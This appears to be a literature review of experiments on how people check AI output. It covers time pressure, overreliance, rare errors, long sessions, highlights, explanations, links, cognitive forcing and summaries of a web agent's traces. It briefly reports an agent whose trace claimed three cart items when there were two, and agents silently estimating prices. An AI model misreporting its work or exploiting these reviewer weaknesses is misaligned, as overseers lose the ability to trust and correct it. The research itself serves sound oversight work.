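In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had its own symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so medical knowledge didn't help. An AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, an acceptable but inferior one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%. It also named an intermediate symptom behind its choice, which participants could check against the rules. The best medicine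 earned a full mark and an inferior one half a mark.

In the main experiment, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had a timer set to 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could overrun. Some saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. In the table, overreliance is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants followed.

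| | No AI | Advice shown first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without timer | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy with timer | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle without timer | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle with timer | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Overreliance without timer | – | 41% | 36% |
| Overreliance with timer | – | 59% | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice first, the timer raised overreliance by 18 points but lowered accuracy by only 3. Accuracy probably fell so little because people who followed the AI more often also followed it when it was right, and because choosing an inferior medicine still earned half a mark.

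With the timer running, people who had to answer before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw it first, but they overrelied on it less. Accuracy did not differ significantly, so Swaroop and colleagues consider showing the advice first better when time is short. A reviewer who must catch serious errors might still prefer the slower method. For the brief, the reviewer would read each figure in the filing before looking at the draft. An extra 14 seconds for each of nine figures would take about two of the three minutes.

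In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. After working against the timer, they kept up the faster pace without it. Relaxing a deadline may therefore not restore careful checking straight away.

Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants into a more reliant and a less reliant half. People mostly stayed in the same half from the first ten minutes to the last ten. With the AI, the less reliant half scored higher than both people working without it and the AI alone. The more reliant half did not reliably beat both. This comparison is partly circular, because people who reject wrong advice will tend to score better. But a similar pattern appeared when the researchers sorted people by their reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

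On hard, timed puzzles, the half of participants who relied more on the advice scored 55% when they saw it first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way. An employer could therefore ask only habitual overreliers to answer first, although this was an exploratory analysis of one 20-minute session. Short personality questionnaires did not reliably identify overreliers in advance, so the employer would have to identify them by checking how people handle errors it already knows about.

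### Judgements that people can hardly check

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used a task that gave participants almost nothing to check the AI against, whereas the alien puzzles put everything needed on the screen. The 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, which people get right only about 55% of the time. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then confirmed or changed their own. The AI was wrong about half of the 24 reviews.

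Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For one third of the reviews, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn it. For another third, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and another also saw highlights on the words associated with it. Another group read a justification that ChatGPT had written to fit the verdict, though it could have justified the opposite verdict just as well.

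The time limit lowered accuracy. In both groups with explanations, participants became less likely to correct a mistake when the AI was right and less likely to keep a right answer when the AI disagreed. Statistical models confirmed the fall in overall accuracy but not these two changes. The threat of losing money did not help either. It made participants 6% less likely to keep a right answer if they saw no explanation and 8% less likely if they read one from ChatGPT.

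Participants averaged about 20 seconds a review with a 30-second time limit and 30 seconds without one. Because they left about a third of the allowed time unused, Haduong and Smith attribute the worse performance under the limit to rushing. A visible countdown can lead reviewers to spend less time checking than the deadline allows.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

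In the second of three experiments, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no time limit. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot. The table compares scores on that puzzle with the scores of the 315 people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Chatbot users, when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
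| Chatbot users, when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The deadline lowered accuracy in all three rows, and Shaw and Nave found no sign that the drop was larger when the chatbot was wrong. People who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with a time limit (72.3%) as without one (74.6%). Some of the lost accuracy may reflect people running out of time, since unfinished puzzles counted as wrong.

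These scores also show how accurate a chatbot must be for consulting it to improve people's scores. With no time limit, chatbot users would score the same as people working alone if the chatbot were right about 44% of the time. With a 30-second limit, it would need to be right only about 35% of the time, because people working alone do so badly under that limit. This assumes that the people who chose to use the chatbot were otherwise like everyone else. If so, a deadline makes relying on an AI more worthwhile on average, even though users still miss most of its errors.

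The word "surrender" may overstate what happened, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people find tempting anyway. In the first experiment, with 359 people and no deadline, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. But participants without a chatbot already got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and a faulty chatbot raised that to 68.5%, an increase of about 14 percentage points.

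The evidence on confidence is clearer. In the same experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overruled 42.3% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often. Because the same people received both money and feedback, it is unclear which one helped. A reviewer of company figures could earn a bonus, but would rarely learn within seconds whether an approved figure was right.

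### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of these participants were lay people recruited online, and the tasks were new to them. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, quotes Shaw describing the puzzle experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". Swaroop and colleagues warn that real decisions often draw on prior knowledge, and that nobody knows whether experts under time pressure would behave like their participants.

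Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, which pathologists routinely do by eye. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with estimates from a real AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images. In both sessions, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

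The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate with the countdown. Their average shift rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong side. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the AI's correct side. Although the AI made the estimates more accurate on average, switches towards it across this threshold introduced more errors than they corrected. Some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, and the study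 had no group that repeated the task without AI.

The countdown did not make harmful switches more frequent; there were 19 in each condition. The final estimates in those cases were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but the difference could be chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, so experience seems to reduce the problem without removing it, at least for a quick visual estimate that nobody can verify in ten seconds.

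Deadlines sometimes make people less likely to follow the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine staff, describes earlier work in which people more readily replaced their first decision with the AI's when they had more time. The effect of time may depend on whether people answer before they see the AI's answer. People who have already answered need time to be persuaded to change their minds, but reviewers of finished drafts usually see the AI's answer first and need time to find fault with it.

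Extra time does not always help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over AI-assisted diagnoses rejected wrong advice more often but also accepted correct advice less often. The experimenters did not control how long people took, so harder cases or more doubtful participants could explain both patterns.

### The effort of objecting

Accepting an output usually takes one click, while rejecting it can mean explaining the problem or finding the right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task similar to checking the brief. Its 2,784 online participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to decide whether the value was correct, with no time limit. Half only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, and the other half also had to type the right one. The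 *Harvard Data Science Review* published the results in April 2026.

People who had to type the right value rejected fewer values overall, so they missed more errors but made fewer false rejections. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to object but no less accurate overall. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a missed error takes ten hours to undo and a false rejection takes half an hour, one extra missed error cancels the time saved by avoiding 20 false rejections.

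The search model can explain the reluctance. The reviewer often does the repair, *R*, while someone else bears most of the later loss, *c*. If a repair takes ten minutes and the reviewer feels only eight minutes of the loss, finding an error leaves the reviewer worse off, so checking is never worthwhile for them. A deadline should make this worse, because typing corrections leaves less time to check the remaining figures. Beck and colleagues did not test correction under a deadline. They suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those the first group flags. A review summary could also reduce the work of objecting by printing the right value beside the draft's.

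Participants made 10 judgements each, and Beck and colleagues scored the last seven, four of which contained errors. The results varied greatly with the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Value that broke a rule about what counts | 31% |

Participants missed about a fifth of the errors that they could have found by comparing numbers, even though the table with the right answer was on the screen. Most also missed the error that required applying the rules, which were printed at the bottom of every screen like a short checklist. Another table showed a correct value, but recognising this required knowing how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. These results come from very few tables and from people without training in accounting.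 A financial analyst would probably do better on the equivalent mistake in the brief, a margin calculated from net income.

Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. At that pace, nine figures would take more than seven minutes.

A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, whereas a larger payment reduced overreliance in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The maze bonus depended on each answer, while the bonus for checking emissions went only to people who beat nine tenths of the others, so many participants may have thought they were unlikely to win it. Whether the first three AI values were right or wrong also had no clear effect on later judgements. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, people sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those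 who viewed it favourably.

### Errors that seldom occur

In that study, more than half of the scored values were wrong. Errors in real AI output are often much rarer, and people miss more of the things they search for when those things are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a target among other objects in a picture. When the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

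People miss rare targets more often partly because they stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which searchers looked at fewer objects and answered "absent" more quickly when targets were rare. People also demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Psychologists call this a shift in the criterion, the amount of evidence someone needs before deciding that a target is present. The criterion is separate from sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other things. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that earlier research consistently attributes the higher miss rate mainly to the shift in criterion.

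A stricter criterion for rejecting drafts also produces fewer false alarms, so it can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of wrong drafts and falsely rejects 7% of right ones. If the reviewer adopts a criterion strict enough to miss 30% of wrong drafts, with no change in sensitivity, the standard signal detection model predicts false rejections of about 0.8% of right drafts. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 drafts, assuming as before that each rejection adds 30 minutes of work and each accepted wrong draft adds 600 minutes.

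| | 1% of drafts wrong | 5% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts accepted, original criterion | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong drafts accepted, strict criterion | 3 | 15 |
| Right drafts rejected, original criterion | 69 | 67 |
| Right drafts rejected, strict criterion | 8 | 7 |
| Total cost, original criterion | 46 hours | 92 hours |
| Total cost, strict criterion | 37 hours | 171 hours |

When 1% of drafts are wrong, the strict reviewer produces a lower total loss despite missing four times as many errors. When 5% are wrong, strictness nearly doubles the loss. The shift toward strictness is therefore most harmful when reviewers underestimate how common errors are.

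The effect also occurs in trained professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work. They spread the scans over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in daily work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts radiologists' miss rates at up to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in airport screeners and drivers.

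Not every study finds the effect. The experiment in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. In several experiments described by Caruso and colleagues, including searches for road hazards and diseased blood cells, the effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. The same was true when people judged whether unfamiliar faces matched, a task more like comparing a draft with a filing than searching a picture is. With immediate feedback, people repeatedly see that "absent" was the correct answer and learn how rare the target is. Reviewers of AI output seldom get such feedback, so the effect could be weaker for them unless they learn in some other way that errors are rare.

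The evidence is mixed on whether slowing people down helps them find rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including forced delays and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them increased the detection of rare targets. That change added short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which forced delays did reduce the shift in criterion, which is people's greater reluctance to report a target when targets are rare. The success of the bursts is the main argument for planting known errors among the outputs that people review.

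### Long sessions

People also miss more when they have been watching for a long time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth studied it in Britain in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals late in their watches. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a clock face in small steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Their detection rate for these double jumps fell by roughly 10 to 15% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

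A watcher who looked away could miss Mackworth's signals, whereas a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening. Mackworth's result therefore applies most directly to someone monitoring an agent as it works, although detection also appears to fall during long code review sessions.

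Reviewers may miss rare errors during long sessions because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If the same holds for documents, a reviewer on the fortieth brief of the afternoon may look straight at the line that reveals an error and still approve the figure.

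## Experiments on highlights, sources, explanations and length

Reviewers can rarely change their deadline or how often the AI is wrong, but whoever prepares a review summary can choose what to include and how much to show. For a single written answer, the main options are coloured highlights, an explanation of why the answer is right, and links or passages from sources.

### Highlights that tie an answer to its facts

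Highlighted Chain of Thought prompts a language model to write out its solution step by step and mark the facts it uses from the question. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) gave models eight worked examples that were already tagged. The model then repeats the new question with numbered tags around its key facts, and puts the matching tag around each phrase in the answer that uses one of them. A short program turns the tags into colours, so a reader can match a phrase in the answer to the fact of the same colour in the question.

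In their own examples, the researchers tagged a phrase only if the question could not be answered without it. This resembles the deletion test for a minimal summary. But the model tags each new question, and if it misses a fact, it will usually fail to highlight it.

To test whether the highlights help people check answers, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 63 university students. Each student judged ten answers to arithmetic problems and questions about a short passage. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other read the same words without them. Both groups had at most two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

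| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

With the highlights, students were about a quarter faster but accepted 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%. One passage about an American football game described three field goals by the same kicker in the final quarter. The model missed the third, did not highlight it and answered "two", so a reader who checked only the highlighted text would have found two real field goals and no sign of a third. In another case, the model calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097, an error that highlighting the question could not reveal.

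Highlights raised accuracy on right answers by 5.66 percentage points and lowered it on wrong ones by 17.38. If a share *q* of the answers is wrong, the overall change in accuracy is

5.66(1 − *q*) − 17.38*q*,

which is zero when *q* is 24.6%. Highlights therefore raise overall accuracy if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. With a similar calculation, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that highlights would improve people's accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 sets of questions. Part of that gain comes from the models, which made fewer mistakes when they had to tag their facts. On a set of spatial puzzles that the models often got wrong, the estimate was a loss of about 2 points.

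The break-even point is much lower if a missed error does more harm than a false rejection. Suppose, as before, that a false rejection adds 30 minutes of work and a missed error adds 600. Highlights then save time overall only if fewer than about 1.8% of answers are wrong, even counting the 15 seconds they save on each answer. With 1,000 answers of which 5% are wrong, they would save about 4 hours of reading and 27 hours of work from false rejections, but add 87 hours of work to undo missed errors.

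The loss on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right ones. Students' scores varied widely, and if the two groups were about equal in size, the loss is about 2.6 times its standard error but the gain is only 0.9 times, so the gain could easily be chance. The scoring also affects both figures, because the researchers counted running out of time as rejecting the answer. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which was scored as correct when the answer was wrong and as a mistake when it was right.

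### Explanations or source passages

An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared reading an AI's explanation with reading the sources behind it. Eighty online participants each judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool fact-checkers.

There were five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, which totaled almost 1,900 words. The third saw the claims and a short explanation that GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, had written from those paragraphs. The explanation included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. The fourth group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw both the paragraphs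 and the single explanation.

| | Claim only | Passages | Explanation | Both sides | Passages and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% | 43% |

Overall, people who read the explanation were about as accurate as those who read the passages (74% versus 73%), and took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Many said they found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or reasoning was faulty.

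When people saw the passages alongside the explanation, their accuracy on claims the AI got wrong was 43%, not clearly better than with the explanation alone, and they took 2.7 minutes. A line from a filing may therefore help less in a review summary if a confident explanation appears next to it.

Showing people arguments for both sides helped them catch wrong verdicts but made them less accurate when the verdict was right. GPT-3.5 could also invent facts to support the wrong side. For one false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that he ranked third in career wins, although he ranked fifth. Readers still need evidence to choose between two opposing explanations.

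Si and colleagues could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict, because the people who read only passages saw neither. For 18.5% of the claims, the passages lacked some of the evidence needed to decide, and people were less accurate on those claims. The explanations were also less accurate there, since GPT-3.5 had written them from the same passages.

### Links and visible contradictions

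*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question, half of them wrongly. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation written by ChatGPT, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither.

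| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Minutes when Theta was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

The rejection rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. As a result, Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones. The differences between columns are more informative than the percentages themselves.

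Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links helped them accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the links removed most of the improvement on wrong answers. Explanations did less harm than in the experiment by Si and colleagues, perhaps because everyone in this experiment saw the AI's verdict, which was misleading enough by itself.

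Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link in the four answers that had them. When people opened a link, they caught 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they didn't, but they took 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. People who chose to click may have been more careful to begin with.

Links can reassure people even if they don't open them. Some participants said they found answers more credible simply because they had sources, and links raised confidence even when Theta was wrong. Someone with 20 seconds for each figure doesn't have a minute to open a web page. Printing the relevant line of the source would remove that step, but Kim and colleagues tested only links.

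Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer as "yes", then listed populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil at about half the total. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may also have been easier for other reasons.

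In the earlier experiment too, people who recognized that an explanation was wrong most often did so because it contradicted itself. Yet about 70% of the people who saw one of Theta's contradictory explanations accepted the wrong answer. For the Brazil question, a review summary could show the result of the division, 49.5%, beside the claim of more than two thirds, so the reader would see the contradiction without having to look for it.

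### How much to show

Evidence on the best length is weak. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, mostly professionals in fields such as finance and healthcare, to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to questions based on a standard test of critical thinking. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers left the reasoning intact but made the conclusion wrong. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length.

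The table gives the estimated share of correct judgements, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) |
| Right answers | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) |

People caught about twice as many errors in medium answers as in short ones, but the intervals overlap. Each length had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, so one unusually easy question could have produced the peak. The statistical model allowed for differences between questions but not between people, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. Longer answers took longer to read, and Friedman and colleagues could not separate the effect of length from that of time. These results don't support a rule that a review summary should be about 70 words long.

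When a wrong answer's conclusion conflicted with the reasoning above it, some participants noticed the "switch at the end", but many missed it and went along with the conclusion. The researchers suggest separating the reasoning from the conclusion on the page so that readers can compare them.

People struggle to follow the reasoning in much longer texts. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a model's written reasoning, and many complained that it was too long, repetitive and badly organised. The researchers then built a tool that checks individual steps against web sources and with a logic solver. It flags suspicious steps and shows the evidence, so users can dismiss false alarms. It also flags a factual claim when the sources it finds conflict or it finds none, which makes missed errors less likely but adds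 false alarms. Users said in interviews that the tool helped them find errors, but interviews don't measure how many errors they would catch against a deadline.

Extra detail can hide even an obvious problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. The model multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added up the results. Everyone saw the same predicted prices, but only some people also saw the fixed amounts.

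One apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without accounting for the unusual combination, so its price was much too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the mistaken price than people who could not see how the model calculated it. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices produced the same result.

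The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note that the apartment's layout was unusual, with no verdict on the price, and the harm from showing the workings almost disappeared. A similar note for the nine-figure brief might read "this filing prints six-month totals before quarterly ones", which would alert the reviewer to a likely error without revealing whether the draft contains it.

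In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. Those who then saw its workings corrected its mistake better than people had in the first two experiments. The researchers also mixed the unusual apartments in with the rest instead of leaving them until last, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Committing to a judgement first

Asking people for their own estimate first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step to a decision that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts closer thought. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve this purpose.

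*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made a suggestion with an explanation and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

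Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. In the three forcing versions, participants had to either answer first, with the chance to revise afterward, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button if they wanted to see it. The table combines these versions, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
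| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people without AI. It did not raise accuracy over all meals. Based on the figures, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled the gain. As with highlighting, whether forcing is worthwhile therefore depends on how common and harmful the AI's errors are.

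People found the forcing versions more complex. They also gave those versions a lower average score for wanting to use the system, though that difference could be due to chance. However, participants who liked and trusted a version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer who chose a review tool by asking staff which they preferred could therefore pick the one that lets through the most errors.

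Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding mental tasks with people who enjoy them less. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient, but only the group that enjoys demanding tasks also chose the best replacement significantly more often. That group liked the forcing versions less than seeing the AI's suggestion immediately.

Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which proposes ways to protect people from manipulative chatbots, describes later research in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they were least effective for people who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

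A 30-second wait before each figure in the nine-figure brief would take four and a half minutes in total, longer than the whole review. Answering first is quicker, adding 14 seconds per timed puzzle in the alien-medicine experiment, but it is still too slow to use for all nine figures. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it should improve the decision substantially.

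In a three-minute review, that could mean hiding the draft's value for one or two figures. The reviewer would pick the right number from the quoted lines of the filing before seeing what the AI wrote. Checking two figures this way, at 14 seconds each, would add about half a minute. These should be figures where mistakes are likely or expensive, such as an operating margin, because this check won't catch errors in the other seven.

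### Better detection or more acceptance

An aid that only makes people more agreeable raises acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers accepted from the percentage of right answers accepted helps distinguish this effect from better checking. A reviewer who accepts everything scores 0, and a perfect reviewer scores 100. In the experiment with Wikipedia passages, a person counts as accepting an answer if they reach the same verdict as GPT-3.5, whether or not they saw its verdict.

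| Change to what people saw | Wrong answers rejected, change in points | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights added to an answer | −17 | 51 | 39 |
| Explanation added to a verdict | −5 | −11 | −5 |
| Links added to a verdict | +10 | −11 | 5 |
| Explanation added to a verdict with links | −9 | 5 | 3 |
| Passages added to a claim | +5 | 10 | 33 |
| Explanation with a verdict in place of passages | −19 | 33 | 22 |
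| Both sides in place of one explanation | +21 | 22 | 29 |

Of the additions in the table, only passages, links and two-sided arguments improved both the score and the detection of wrong answers, and two-sided arguments did so only in comparison with a one-sided explanation. Adding an explanation to a bare verdict raised the score slightly but left more errors uncaught, so its main effect was to make people accept the AI's answers more often. Highlights saved time but made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

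Cognitive forcing and notes about unusual features also helped people resist wrong AI output, though cognitive forcing took more time and made people less accurate when the AI was right. These results favour a brief that prints the relevant line of the filing beside each figure, notes anything unusual in the filing, and leaves out any paragraph arguing that the figure is correct.

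## Experiments on summaries of an AI agent's work

An agent's answer may be a single price, while the evidence for it is spread over many web pages and dozens of steps. A review summary must then select from the agent's trace as well as from the sources. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft studies of this problem. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. Its ordinary trace shows a plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

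### What reviewers missed in the ordinary trace

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used an AI agent to run three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with an annual Seattle Aquarium membership instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits. Participants could change the plan or take over the browser at any point.

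Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. A $10 error in one child's ticket price changes the result by $40 over four visits.

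The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could claim different prices. Two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching then. Ticket prices also varied by day. The three people who saw this wanted to use different prices (the average, the highest or the weekend price), so the right answer depended on which price was chosen.

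The trace itself could be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it showed three items added to the cart when the cart held only two, and the participant believed it. A summary written from that trace would have repeated the mistake. Other participants saw a warning sign and did not act on it. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

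### Flowchart, citation and specification

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. Each appeared beside the agent's answer, and the full trace was available on the same screen.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design was a short paragraph justifying the answer, with underlined phrases. Clicking a box or a phrase opened a screenshot with the relevant part highlighted.

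The specification design gave two lists instead of following the order of events. One contained requirements, the statements that must be true for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. The other contained assumptions, the choices that affected the answer but the user had never specified. For the aquarium, the requirements could include "found the day price for a child of five" and "multiplied the day tickets by four visits". The assumptions could include "the family does not live in Washington State" and "the family brings no guests".

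Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished answers with each design. Two of the three were wrong.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average minutes, wrong answers | 7.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Average minutes, right answers | 5.3 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Visits to the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

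The percentages for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23. Each design had its own questions, so the specification may have had errors that were easier to find. The researchers also counted a reply of insufficient information as correct for both wrong answers in the citation design, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs.

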